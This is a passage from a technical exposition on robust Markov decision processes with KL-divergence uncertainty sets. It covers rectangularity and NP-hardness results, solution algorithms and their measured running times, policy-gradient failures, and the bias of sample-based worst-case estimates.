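The optimal probabilities may still be irrational. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions, $\gamma=1/2$ and one unknown probability that can take any value from 0 to 1. If the planner takes the first action with probability $x$, the robust value is the smaller of $4(1-x)/(2-x)$ and $2x/(1+x)$. The best $x$ makes them equal, so $x=\sqrt3-1\approx0.732$. This ambiguity set is a polytope, a region bounded by linear constraints, so the irrational number does not come from the logarithms in KL divergence. In an (s,a)-rectangular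 problem, the planner never needs such a policy, because one fixed action per state is enough.

### What independence costs

Independence lets the adversary push every row to its limit in the most harmful direction. In the business example, the adversary gave two different values to a quantity that the modeller knew had only one. Pushing every row to its limit also describes estimation error poorly. If ten rows have independent errors, and each has a 5 percent chance of being as harmful as its ball allows, the chance that all ten are that harmful at once is about one in ten trillion.

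A modeller might therefore prefer one budget for the whole model:

$$\sum_{s,a}D\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,q_{s,a}\big)\le\delta.$$

Likelihood regions for a complete transition matrix have a similar form, with the divergences reversed and weighted by the number of observations. Confidence regions built from a single recorded trajectory can also link the rows.

With a single budget, however, the values of the individual states are no longer enough to describe the problem. Suppose states A and B each offer one action that succeeds 90 percent of the time, with success again worth 10, and that they share a budget of 0.1. If the process always starts in A, the adversary uses the whole budget there and the value is 7.43. The same is true of B. If a coin toss decides the starting state, the adversary has to split the budget and the value is 7.93. The robust Bellman equation still gives 7.43 for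 the coin toss, because it lets the adversary use the full budget in both states.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, asked which sets avoid this problem. Their answer depends on a condition they call simultaneous solvability, which requires that, whatever the values of the outcomes, one model in the set is the worst choice in every state. The shared budget fails this condition because no model can use the full 0.1 in both A and B.

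S-rectangular sets, which include the (s,a)-rectangular ones, are provably the only sets for which dynamic programming works in general. More precisely, Grand-Clément's version of the theorem requires the convex hull of the set (the set plus all mixtures of its members) to be s-rectangular. The proof that no other sets work starts with a convex set that is not a product of separate sets for each state. Some model outside this set takes each state's rows from a model inside it, and a linear function separates that outside model from the set. Using the function's coefficients as rewards, with $\gamma=0$, creates a problem in which the Bellman equation gives a lower return than any model in the set can produce.

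This theorem covers every compact set, so it applies directly to a KL budget shared across states, unless the budget is so large that it never binds. It shows that the equation fails for some reward functions, but not necessarily for all.

When rows are linked, there may also be no single policy that is best from every starting distribution. Suppose $p$ is an unknown probability within a KL radius of 0.1 of one half, so it lies between 0.28 and 0.72. In state A, the planner receives 1 with probability $1-p$. In state B, the planner can accept a bet that wins 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise loses 1.

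A planner who starts in B should refuse the bet, because the bet's worst-case expected value is −0.44. If a coin toss picks A or B as the starting state, always refusing gives a robust value of 0.14, while accepting half the time gives 0.25 for every $p$, because the bet pays off when state A does badly. The best choice in B therefore depends on how the starting state is chosen. Grand-Clément shows that among compact convex uncertainty sets, only the s-rectangular ones rule out this dependence for all rewards.

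### Evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard

Even where one equation fails, another method might still be fast. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that for general ambiguity sets, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. All the hardness results here therefore rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP, which is unproved.

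Grand-Clément gives a clear proof of this kind, adapted from one by Joel Goh and coauthors. It starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a given list of one-way roads between $n$ towns allows a tour that visits every town once and returns home.

Let the towns be states, and let the planner earn 1 on each visit to the home town, where the process starts. The planner has no choices. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of the roads into it. To minimise the discounted return, the adversary has to keep the process away from home for as long as possible.

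Under the condition on incoming roads, the average time between visits home is at most $n$ steps. Varying that time does not help the adversary, because with discounting, coming home early adds more to the return than coming home equally late takes away. The return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it equals this bound only if the process comes home after exactly $n$ steps every time. That requires a tour even if the adversary randomises, because a randomised model is a mixture of deterministic ones, and in each of these the route from home would have to be a tour. With five towns and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is about 2.44. An algorithm that could decide whether the worst-case return is at most this bound would also decide whether a tour exists.

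Without the condition on incoming roads, the problem becomes easy, because each town has its own independent row and the robust Bellman equation applies.

The ambiguity set in this proof is a polytope, but a version with KL balls is just as hard. If a town has $k$ outgoing roads and its ball is centred on equal probabilities for them, a radius of $\log k$ admits every distribution over those roads. Adding the condition on incoming roads then recovers the original set. The proof does not cover small balls, or a single KL budget with no other constraint. For such a budget, the theorem on dynamic programming shows that the Bellman equation can fail, but not that the problem is NP-hard. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that other algorithms can exploit special structure, as some do for sets defined by norms.

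### Two models are enough to make planning hard

If the ambiguity set contains only two transition models, it is easy to evaluate a policy by computing its return under each and taking the worse. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that finding the best policy can still be NP-hard.

His planner passes through $n$ stages, each with a positive whole-number weight, and takes one of two actions at each. Under one model, the first action costs the stage's weight and the second costs nothing. Under the other model, the costs are reversed. Suppose the weights are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Taking the first action at the stages with weights 7 and 8, and the second action elsewhere, costs 15 under both models. Any less even division costs more than 15 under one of them. Finding the best deterministic policy therefore determines whether the weights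 can be split into two groups with equal sums. This is the set partition problem, which is NP-hard.

A planner who tosses a coin at every stage also has an expected cost of 15 under both models, so this construction does not make randomised policies hard to optimise. To make them hard to optimise too, Li adds a second choice at each stage, with a possible extra cost of 1. The combined cost under the two models is then lowest only if the planner makes both choices without randomising, so the problem is again to split the weights evenly.

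These results apply only to policies without memory. In both constructions the first transition reveals which model is true, so a policy that remembers it can avoid every later cost. Li excludes such policies because the memory they need can grow exponentially with the horizon. The proofs also do not rule out a fast method for problems whose costs are small whole numbers, because set partition is hard only when the numbers have many digits.

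The result for deterministic policies extends to a KL set of any positive radius, provided that all the rows vary together. Suppose the first action incurs the cost with probability $\lambda$ and the second with probability $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is unknown, the same at every stage, and nominally one half. At a radius of 0.1, $\lambda$ can range from 0.28 to 0.72. The worst-case cost is half the total weight plus 0.22 times the absolute difference between the two groups' weights, so the planner still has to find an even split. The proof for randomised policies does not carry over, because values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 bring back some of the extra cost.

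Gradient methods can also settle on a poor policy. In another of Li's two-model examples, let $x$ be the probability of taking the second action at the first step, and suppose the planner makes the later choice as well as possible. The worst-case cost is then

$$\min\{x,\;1-2x\}.$$

This cost is 0 at $x=0$, rises to 1/3 at $x=1/3$ and falls to −1 at $x=1$. A method that starts near $x=0$ and only reduces the cost will stop at $x=0$ and miss the best policy. In an ordinary MDP, the expected return has no suboptimal local optima like this one.

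### Factor models

Some researchers have tried to link rows in a way that keeps the problem solvable. In a factor model, each row is a known mixture of $r$ unknown distributions, called factors, and the adversary chooses each factor from its own set:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^r u_{sa}(i)\,w_i,\qquad w_i\in\mathcal W_i.$$

A workshop might treat every fault as a known mix of a minor and a major fault, so that a change in how major repairs turn out changes many rows of the transition matrix at once. Papers call uncertainty sets with this structure r-rectangular, and the early papers presented them as tractable.

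They are tractable if the reward depends only on the current state and action. The most harmful choice of factor $i$ then minimises $\sum_{s'}w_i(s')V(s')$, which does not depend on the current state. The same choice is therefore worst in every state, so simultaneous solvability holds.

But the link between rows then has no effect on the robust value. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that each stationary policy has the same worst-case return over the factor set as over the smallest rectangular set containing it, so using factors instead of that rectangular set does not make the model less pessimistic.

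If the reward also depends on the next state, the harm from factor $i$ depends on $r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')$, so the worst choice of that factor can differ between states and actions. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard, even with a single factor. He credits ChatGPT with finding the proof.

A process moves among $n$ people, some of whom are friends. Each period, it draws a person from the same unknown distribution, whoever came before. The reward is 0 if two successive people are friends and 1 if they are not, or if the same person comes up twice in a row. To keep the reward low, the adversary favors a large group of mutual friends, in which repeats are rare. An even distribution over $k$ mutual friends gives an expected reward of $1/k$ per period, and a theorem of Motzkin and Straus shows that no distribution gives a lower expected reward than an even one over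 the largest such group. The worst-case return therefore determines the size of that group, and finding this size is the NP-hard clique problem.

Here the factor can be any distribution over the $n$ people, and these distributions form the KL ball of radius $\log n$ around the uniform distribution. The hardness result therefore applies to KL factor models with that radius, but the proof does not cover smaller radii.

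With next-state rewards, a single factor can also make memory useful. Grand-Clément's example has two states, and the same unknown coin decides the next state every period. The planner's reward depends on guessing which way the coin will land. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy without memory has a robust value of −3.33. A policy that watches one toss and then bets on that side forever guarantees −2.66. The coin may have any bias, so the uncertainty set is a KL ball of radius $\log 2$ around a fair coin. This set is convex, unlike the one in the earlier example where memory helped. Memory helps here because the rows are linked across states.

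### Counting the adversary's deviations

Another approach, the "lightning does not strike twice" model, lets the adversary depart from the nominal model at most $k$ times along a trajectory. The planner adds the number of past deviations to the state, which multiplies the number of states by $k+1$. On this larger state space the adversary's choices are independent again, so dynamic programming works. The resulting policy's action in an original state may depend on how many deviations the adversary has left.

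This requires the planner to know when a deviation has occurred. Grand-Clément considers this a serious limitation because a planner normally sees only the next state, not the probabilities that produced it. If a machine with a nominal breakdown probability of 10 percent breaks down, the owner cannot tell whether the adversary had raised that probability.

The remaining KL budget can be any number between 0 and $\delta$, so the enlarged state space is infinite. A planner could round the remaining budget to a grid, but would still have to observe how much the adversary had used.

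## Solving the problem when the nominal model is known: algorithms and running times

For a rectangular ambiguity set, solving the robust Bellman equation solves the robust Markov decision process. The standard method starts from a guess at the values and repeatedly updates it by substituting it into the equation. The running time depends on how accurately the planner solves the adversary's problem at each step and on how close the discount factor is to 1.

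### Robust value iteration

The inputs are the nominal rows, the rewards, the radius $\delta$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and a target accuracy $\varepsilon$. In each sweep, the planner uses the one-variable dual to solve the adversary's problem for every state and action, then gives each state the value of its best action.

The inner solutions are never exact. If each update is off by at most $\eta$, the largest error after sweep $t$ satisfies

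$$e_{t+1}\le\gamma e_t+\eta.$$

The initial error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per sweep, while the inner errors accumulate to at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. An inner accuracy of $\eta=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ keeps the accumulated inner error below $\varepsilon/2$, and about $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log(2e_0/\varepsilon)$ sweeps bring the initial error below $\varepsilon/2$. For exact updates, Grand-Clément gives a stopping rule that does not require knowing $e_0$. If a sweep would change no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, the current values are within $\varepsilon$ of the robust ones.

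If the values are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, the policy that is best according to them may still fall short of the optimum by up to $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Take a problem with 100 states, 10 actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, so values can reach 100. To guarantee a policy within 0.1 of the best, the planner needs values within about 0.0005. That takes roughly 1,300 sweeps, with each inner problem solved to within $2.5\times10^{-6}$. At $\delta=0.1$, each inner problem requires halving the interval for the temperature about 30 times.

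Robust value iteration needs about as many sweeps as ordinary value iteration, because both Bellman operators contract at the same rate. The only extra work is the bisection in each update. An ordinary MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions takes about $A S^2$ operations per sweep. For (s,a)-rectangular KL sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui find that the bisection multiplies this count by a factor logarithmic in the accuracy.

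Every temperature gives a lower bound on the worst case. So if the first guess is below the robust values, all later guesses are too, even if the inner search stops early.

Policy iteration alternates between computing the robust value of the current policy and improving the policy. Computing that value means solving the adversary's MDP, so each round takes much more computation than a sweep of value iteration. Partial policy iteration is a compromise that evaluates each policy only approximately before improving it.

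### When the actions in a state share a budget

If the ambiguity set is only s-rectangular, the planner may need to randomise and the adversary has to divide one budget among the actions, so the update at each state is a game between them. In *Robust φ-Divergence MDPs*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2022) split this game into separate problems for each action. They extended the work in February 2026.

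The order of play does not matter here, so we can assume the adversary moves first. It then tries to make the best action as bad as possible within the budget. To test whether the adversary can keep the state's value at or below a number $\theta$, the planner computes, for each action, the smallest KL divergence that lowers that action's value to $\theta$. The adversary can do it if these divergences sum to at most the budget. The planner then finds the state's value by bisection on $\theta$.

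Suppose two actions each lead to an outcome worth 10 or 0. The first yields 10 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8, and they share a budget of 0.1.

| Target $\theta$ | Divergence for the first action | Divergence for the second action | Total | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.511 | 0.223 | 0.734 | The value is above 5 |
| 7.5 | 0.092 | 0.007 | 0.0997 | The value is at most 7.5 |
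| 6.25 | 0.268 | 0.081 | 0.349 | The value is above 6.25 |

With further steps, the value settles just below 7.5. Always taking the first action would guarantee only 7.43, so the weaker action helps because it forces the adversary to use part of its budget there.

An action whose nominal value is already below $\theta$ needs no divergence. If every outcome of some action is worth more than $\theta$, no budget is large enough to lower that action's value to $\theta$, so the state's value must be higher than $\theta$.

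Each of these smallest-divergence problems is a KL projection, solved by the search for $\alpha=1/\lambda$ described earlier. At the solution, $\alpha$ is the extra divergence the adversary would need per unit of further reduction in that action's value. The planner's best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its $\alpha$. In the example, the two values of $\alpha$ are about 0.110 and 0.029, so the planner takes the first action 79 percent of the time. With these probabilities, a little extra divergence lowers the planner's expected value by the same amount whichever action the adversary uses it on.

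The projections have to be quite accurate, because their errors add up across actions and an error in the total acts like an error in the budget. If $\bar R$ is the largest possible value, the worst-case value is a convex function of the budget and falls by at most $\bar R$ in all, so its slope at $\delta$ is at most $\bar R/\delta$. Ho and colleagues accordingly show that an update accurate to $\varepsilon$ needs each projection to be accurate to

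$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\delta}{2A\bar R+A\varepsilon}.$$

For 10 actions, $\bar R=100$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about $5\times10^{-7}$. A sweep over all states then takes time of order

$$S^2A\log A\;\cdot\;\log\frac{\bar R^2\log(1/p_{\min})}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\;\cdot\;\log\frac{\bar R}{\varepsilon}.$$

The last factor counts the steps of the outer bisection, and the other logarithms come from the inner bisection. The smallest positive probability, $p_{\min}$, appears inside two logarithms, so rare outcomes hardly slow the computation.

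Without the accuracy terms, the running time is about $AS^2\log A$, compared with $AS^2$ for an ordinary MDP. The 2022 paper gives $S^2\log A$ for the ordinary sweep, but this is too low because a sweep has to read all $AS^2$ transition probabilities. A general-purpose interior-point solver, which treats the update as one large convex problem, takes about $A^3S^3$ in practice. For KL sets this figure is only empirical, because the commercial solvers for this class of problem have no proof of polynomial running time.

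### Measured running times

In their 2022 experiments, Ho and colleagues compared their method with MOSEK, a commercial solver, on random problems. For a single projection with 1,000 possible next states, their method took 0.2 milliseconds and MOSEK took 48. For a full Bellman update with 100 states and 100 actions, their method took 22 milliseconds and MOSEK took 3.4 seconds. With 300 of each, their method took 0.18 seconds and MOSEK took 216 seconds, more than 1,200 times as long.

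The 2026 experiments are more informative because they time value iteration from start to finish. All runs used a discount factor of 0.99, a KL budget of 0.005 for each state, and a single processor thread. In the synthetic problems, an action could lead to 30 percent of the states.

| Problem | Ho and colleagues' method | MOSEK |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 10 states, 10 actions | 1.3 s | 68 s |
| Synthetic, 20 states, 20 actions | 7.0 s | 778 s |
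| Synthetic, 100 states, 10 actions | 160 s | 11,914 s |
| Synthetic, 100 states, 100 actions | 547 s | numerical failure |
| Machine replacement, 20 states | 3.1 s | 46 s |
| Inventory, 50 states | 37 s | 1,021 s |
| Taxi, a standard reinforcement-learning test | 4,476 s | numerical failure |

MOSEK failed on every synthetic problem with 30 or more actions, so the specialised method is more reliable as well as faster for KL sets.

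The times are still long for such small problems. Two nested searches of 30 steps each pass over every row 900 times per sweep, so even with a logarithmic overhead, a problem that an ordinary MDP solver would finish almost at once can take an hour. The running time also depends on the divergence. On the Taxi problem, Ho and colleagues needed 1,298 seconds for the reversed KL ball and 560 seconds for a set based on the sum of absolute differences, which needs no inner bisection. An (s,a)-rectangular KL set needs no outer bisection, which is a practical reason to choose this simpler set when the problem is large.

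### First-order methods

Solving every state's game accurately wastes computation in early sweeps, when the values are still far from correct. In 2021, Grand-Clément and Kroer proposed a first-order method that solves the games approximately between value updates, adjusting the planner's action probabilities and the adversary's rows in small gradient steps. The approximate solutions become more accurate over time.

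At iteration $\ell$, an update of the first-order method takes about $\ell^2S^2A\log(1/\varepsilon)$ operations. By Ho and colleagues' analysis, the total for a KL set is of order $S^3A^2\varepsilon^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the work by more than ten. The running time of Ho and colleagues' own method depends on accuracy only through $\log^3(1/\varepsilon)$.

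With 300 states and 300 actions, a single update took 0.18 seconds with the bisection method. The first-order method took 1.5 seconds for its third update, about eight times as long, and 4.3 seconds for its fifth. These timings come from the paper that proposed the bisection method, but they cover early updates, which take the first-order method less time than later ones.

### Exact policy gradients

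A planner can also improve the policy directly with projected subgradient descent. Each iteration finds a worst-case model for the current policy, computes how the return under that model changes with each action probability, moves the probabilities a small step in the improving direction, and adjusts them so that they are valid. The method is called exact when the planner can compute the worst-case model and the gradient without sampling error.

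The method seemed attractive because it does not need a robust Bellman equation. A planner can apply it, for example, to an ambiguity set with only a few models, where a policy's worst case is easy to find. Papers from 2023 onward claimed that it reaches a nearly optimal policy for any compact ambiguity set if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Their proofs relied on subgradient dominance, a property that bounds a policy's distance from the optimum by a constant times the improvement its subgradients predict. Under this property, a policy with no predicted improvement must be optimal.

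*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, April 2026) showed that this is false. Its counterexample has three states, two actions and two models, with $\gamma=0.9$. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1 and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505, yet every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost. If the method starts at the second policy with a small step size $\eta$, no action probability ever moves by more than $3\eta$. Li's two-model example has a similar trap, but the new counterexample also satisfies the condition on starting states that the earlier proofs required.

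Such traps can arise when two models are both worst for the current policy but improving the policy under each requires opposite changes. Smaller steps do not help, and neither would a better algorithm in general. Kitamura and colleagues prove that for finite sets of models, even finding an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard, although evaluating one is easy. The result holds for any error below $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. With costs between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is about 3.6, while the total discounted cost is at most 10. The proof uses a reduction from the logic problem 3-SAT and covers policies that depend only on the current state.

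A second hardness result holds even for (s,a)-rectangular transition sets. It is NP-hard to decide whether any policy can keep several kinds of cost, such as money and injuries, each below its own limit in the worst case. The difficulty comes from having several costs, because the model that is worst for one may not be worst for another.

The gradient method works if each policy has a unique worst-case transition model, which is often true when the planner penalises KL divergence instead of limiting it. It also works if, among the worst-case models for a policy, one gives the highest cost for every action in every state. All (s,a)-rectangular sets meet this condition, so the method is sound when each state-action pair has its own KL ball.

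Kitamura and colleagues' guarantee is very weak, however. The number of updates is of order

$$\frac{A^4S^2}{\varepsilon^4\,\mu_{\min}^4\,(1-\gamma)^{18}},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest starting probability of any state. At $\gamma=0.9$, the last factor alone contributes $10^{18}$. The authors do not know whether the bound is tight, and actual runs may be far shorter, but nothing in it suggests using gradients where value iteration is available. For s-rectangular sets, including a shared KL budget, they leave open whether subgradient dominance holds and conjecture that it does.

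### When the discount factor is part of the input

For a fixed discount factor, value iteration solves rectangular KL problems to any given accuracy in polynomial time. However, the number of sweeps grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which can be exponentially large in the number of digits in $\gamma$. For example, $\gamma=0.999999$ has six decimal places, but value iteration may need more than ten million sweeps.

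Ordinary MDPs avoid this problem because they can be written as linear programs. The planner minimises the sum of the values, subject to each state's value being at least $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ for every action. These programs can be solved in polynomial time for any $\gamma$. In a robust MDP, the right-hand side also contains the adversary's minimum, so each value must be at least a minimum of linear functions, and this constraint does not give a convex region.

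Grand-Clément and Petrik found a convex formulation that avoids this obstacle, and Grand-Clément's notes outline the steps. First, the planner pays a small penalty for departing from uniformly random actions, equal to $1/b$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the uniform one. This lowers the robust values by at most $\log A/(b(1-\gamma))$. Next, the planner replaces each value $V(s)$ by $x(s)=e^{bV(s)}$ and maximises $\sum_s x(s)$ subject to

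$$x(s)\le\min_{P\in\mathcal P_s}\ \frac1A\sum_a e^{b\,r(s,a)}\prod_{s'}x(s')^{\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

In each product, the exponents add up to $\gamma$, which is less than 1, so the product is a concave function of $x$. Sums and minimums of concave functions are also concave, so the constraints define a convex region.

The difficulty is that the numbers can become too large. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of at most $\varepsilon$, $b$ has to be about $\log A/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$, and $x$ can reach $e^{b/(1-\gamma)}$. With 10 actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $10^{1000}$, while the largest number that standard double precision can represent is about $10^{308}$. Ho and colleagues consider the formulation remarkable because it might eventually lead to a proof that robust MDPs are solvable in polynomial time, but do not consider it computationally efficient.

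### The link with stochastic games

Satia and Lave observed that a robust MDP is a zero-sum stochastic game, which helps explain why such a proof is hard to find. In an (s,a)-rectangular problem, the players take turns, so each original step becomes two moves and the discount factor per move is $\sqrt\gamma$. With s-rectangular sets, the players move simultaneously.

In a stochastic game, each player sees the other's past moves, whereas the planner in a robust MDP never observes which rows the adversary chose. With discounting, this difference does not affect the value, because both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. It can matter for the long-run average reward. Grand-Clément uses the link between robust MDPs and stochastic games to show that an (s,a)-rectangular problem with finitely many models has an optimal policy with one fixed action per state for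 the average reward too. For simultaneous moves, the corresponding game theorem relies on strategies that depend on the opponent's past moves, so it does not apply directly to robust MDPs.

Conversely, any finite turn-based game with discounting can be translated into a robust MDP with KL balls, provided the modeller can set a radius for each row. A nominal row that leads to one state with certainty has a ball containing only itself, so the adversary cannot change it. A row that gives equal probability to $k$ states, with radius $\log k$, lets the adversary choose any of them. Rows with radius zero represent chance moves.

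An algorithm for KL problems that runs in time polynomial in the number of digits of $\gamma$ and of the required accuracy would therefore also solve all those games in polynomial time. Whether the games can be solved in polynomial time was an open question in game theory for decades.

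## Estimating the worst case from samples: bias, unseen outcomes and corrections

The algorithms so far took the nominal model as given, but a learner usually has only samples from it. Suppose the learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The simplest approach is to draw $n$ next states for each state and action, treat the observed frequencies $\hat q$ as the nominal row, and run robust value iteration. The worst-case value computed from the frequencies is called the plug-in estimate. Wang and colleagues analyse this procedure in their 2026 paper.

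In an ordinary MDP, the plug-in estimate of an expected next value is correct on average, but the robust plug-in estimate is too high on average for a fixed value function, so the learner underestimates how much the worst-case environment can lower the value.

### Why the plug-in estimate is optimistic

Let $F(q)$ be the true worst-case value of one row. By the dual formula, $F(q)=\max_{\lambda}\{-\lambda\log Z(\lambda)-\lambda\delta\}$, where $Z(\lambda)$ is the average of $e^{-V/\lambda}$ under $q$.

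The plug-in estimate $F(\hat q)$ replaces $Z(\lambda)$ with the sample average $\hat Z(\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_i e^{-V(x_i)/\lambda}$, which is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. But taking the logarithm biases the estimate upward, because $-\log$ is convex and so, by Jensen's inequality, the expected value of $-\log\hat Z(\lambda)$ is at least $-\log Z(\lambda)$.

The maximum pushes it up again, because the program picks the $\lambda$ that gives the highest result on this particular sample. The average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. Writing $\hat g(\lambda)$ for the estimated dual function, the two steps give

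$$\mathbb E[F(\hat q)]\;\ge\;\max_\lambda\mathbb E[\hat g(\lambda)]\;\ge\;F(q).$$

The earlier action leads to 10 with probability 0.9 and to 0 otherwise, and its true worst-case value is 7.43 at $\delta=0.1$. With ten samples, the estimate is exactly 7.43 if one outcome is 0, 6.05 if two are, and 10 if none are. The expected estimate is 7.86, which is 0.43 too high. Keeping $\lambda$ at its true optimum of 8.81 would lower the expected estimate to 7.55. The logarithm therefore accounts for 0.11 of the bias, and the maximum over $\lambda$ accounts for the rest.

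| Samples $n$ | Average plug-in estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 8.60 |
| 4 | 8.28 |
| 10 | 7.86 |
| 100 | 7.45 |
| Unlimited | 7.43 |

In large samples, the bias here is about $2/n$ and the standard deviation of the estimate is about $4.6/\sqrt n$. At $n=100$ they are 0.02 and 0.46, so the bias hardly matters to a planner who uses all the samples at once, but it matters a great deal to an algorithm that processes them in small batches. With 10,000 samples, a single estimate from all of them has a bias of 0.0002, while the average of a thousand estimates, each from ten samples, has a bias of 0.43. The random error is about 0.05 in both cases.

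The inequality holds for a fixed value function. When a program also computes the values from the same samples, their errors interact with the errors in the row, and the final robust value can be too high or too low.

### Outcomes the sample missed

Most of the bias in the ten-sample example comes from datasets with no failures. A failure with probability 0.1 is absent from about 35 percent of ten-sample datasets, and the estimated robust value is then 10 instead of 7.43. This estimate exceeds even the true nominal average of 9, which makes no allowance for model error.

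A larger radius does not help, because no KL ball can add an outcome that its centre omits.

Rarer failures take more samples to detect. A hundred samples miss a failure of probability 0.01 about 37 percent of the time, and at $\delta=0.1$ the adversary can raise that probability to about 0.08. When the samples miss the failure, the estimated nominal average and the estimated worst case are both 10, which is 0.1 above the true average of 9.9 and 0.8 above the true worst case of 9.2.

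These errors also affect which action the learner picks. Suppose a safe action is always worth 8. It is the robust choice, because the risky action guarantees only 7.43. With ten samples, the learner picks the risky action whenever it has seen no failures, so it is wrong 35 percent of the time. If there are five such risky actions, at least one of them shows no failures in its samples 88 percent of the time, and the learner then picks a risky action over the safe one.

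Invented observations, as in a maximum a posteriori set, restore the missing outcomes only if the modeller thought of them.

### Why rare outcomes and low temperatures magnify errors

For small errors in the frequencies, the error in the worst-case value is approximately

$$F(\hat q)-F(q)\approx-\lambda\sum_x\frac{p_\lambda(x)}{q(x)}\,\big(\hat q(x)-q(x)\big),$$

where $p_\lambda$ is the tilted distribution at the optimal temperature. An error in the frequency of outcome $x$ therefore counts in proportion to how much the adversary multiplies that outcome's probability. The adversary multiplies rare bad outcomes most, and these are also the outcomes with the fewest observations.

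The next table varies the failure probability in the example, with $\delta=0.1$. Its third column shows how much the worst-case value changes when the estimated failure probability changes by 0.1 percentage points. The same error changes the ordinary average by 0.01.

| True failure probability | Worst-case failure probability | Effect of a 0.1-point error | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
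|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7% | 0.015 | 29 |
| 1% | 8.0% | 0.033 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.10 | 2,995 |

A lower temperature has a similar effect. As $\lambda$ falls, the terms for the better outcomes shrink towards zero, and $Z$ depends almost entirely on the frequency of the worst outcome. If that outcome is also the rarest, the adversary can multiply its probability by nearly $1/p_{\min}$, so a small error in its frequency can shift the worst-case value by nearly $\lambda/p_{\min}$ times the error. For the failure with probability 1 percent, the effect of such an error peaks near $\lambda=1.5$, at about 13 times its effect on the ordinary average.

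At still lower temperatures, the estimate approaches the lowest value in the sample, so it depends less on how often the worst outcome appeared and more on whether it appeared at all. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, argue that a learner needs at least about $1/p_{\min}$ samples because, in the worst case, it has to observe every possible outcome.

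### Why Q-learning cannot simply use the robust target

The plug-in approach stores a whole estimated model. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that can mean ten million probabilities. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, stores only one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, its estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After a transition to $s'$ with reward $r$, it updates

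$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_bQ(s',b)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The term in square brackets is called the target. A single target is very noisy, but for the current $Q$ it is correct on average, so the errors cancel out over many updates.

Replacing the next value in the Q-learning target with its plug-in worst case does not make the algorithm robust when the sample is a single transition. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* that the estimated row then gives $s'$ probability 1, so the KL ball around it contains no other distribution and the target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning. In the example, the targets average 9 instead of 7.43, and the algorithm learns the non-robust value however long it runs. Smaller steps do not help, because they average the targets more thoroughly but do not change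 their mean.

If the planner penalises divergence at a fixed $\lambda$, the learner can average $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ over many transitions and then take the logarithm, as in robust fitted-Z iteration. If the planner instead limits divergence, the learner must also find the right $\lambda$ for each state and action, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

Other divergences cause similar bias. For a chi-square set, Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025) note in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning* that the robust target contains the square root of an average, which cannot be estimated without bias from a single transition. They rewrite the target in a variational form and hold it fixed for a block of updates at a time.

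### Multilevel Monte Carlo: removing the bias with random batch sizes

Liu and colleagues built an estimator of the robust target that is correct on average although each update uses finitely many samples. It relies on a telescoping sum. Let $F_n$ be the average plug-in estimate from $n$ samples. Then

$$F(q)=F_1+(F_2-F_1)+(F_4-F_2)+(F_8-F_4)+\cdots$$

In the example, the sum begins $9.00-0.40-0.32-\cdots$ and converges to 7.43. The estimator picks one of the differences at random, estimates it, and divides by the probability of having picked it:

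1. Draw a level $N$, where $N=n$ has probability $p_n=g(1-g)^n$ for $n=0,1,2,\dots$ and $g$ is a number the designer chooses.
2. Draw $2^{N+1}$ next states.
3. Compute the plug-in estimate from all of them, from the odd-numbered half and from the even-numbered half. Let $\Delta_N$ be the first minus the average of the other two.
4. Return $V(x_1)+\Delta_N/p_N$, where $x_1$ is the first next state drawn.

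The average of $\Delta_n$ is $F_{2^{n+1}}-F_{2^n}$, and dividing by $p_n$ exactly cancels the probability of drawing level $n$, so the estimator is unbiased.

The choice of $g$ involves a trade-off. The expected number of samples is

$$\sum_{n\ge0}g(1-g)^n\,2^{n+1}=\frac{2g}{2g-1}$$

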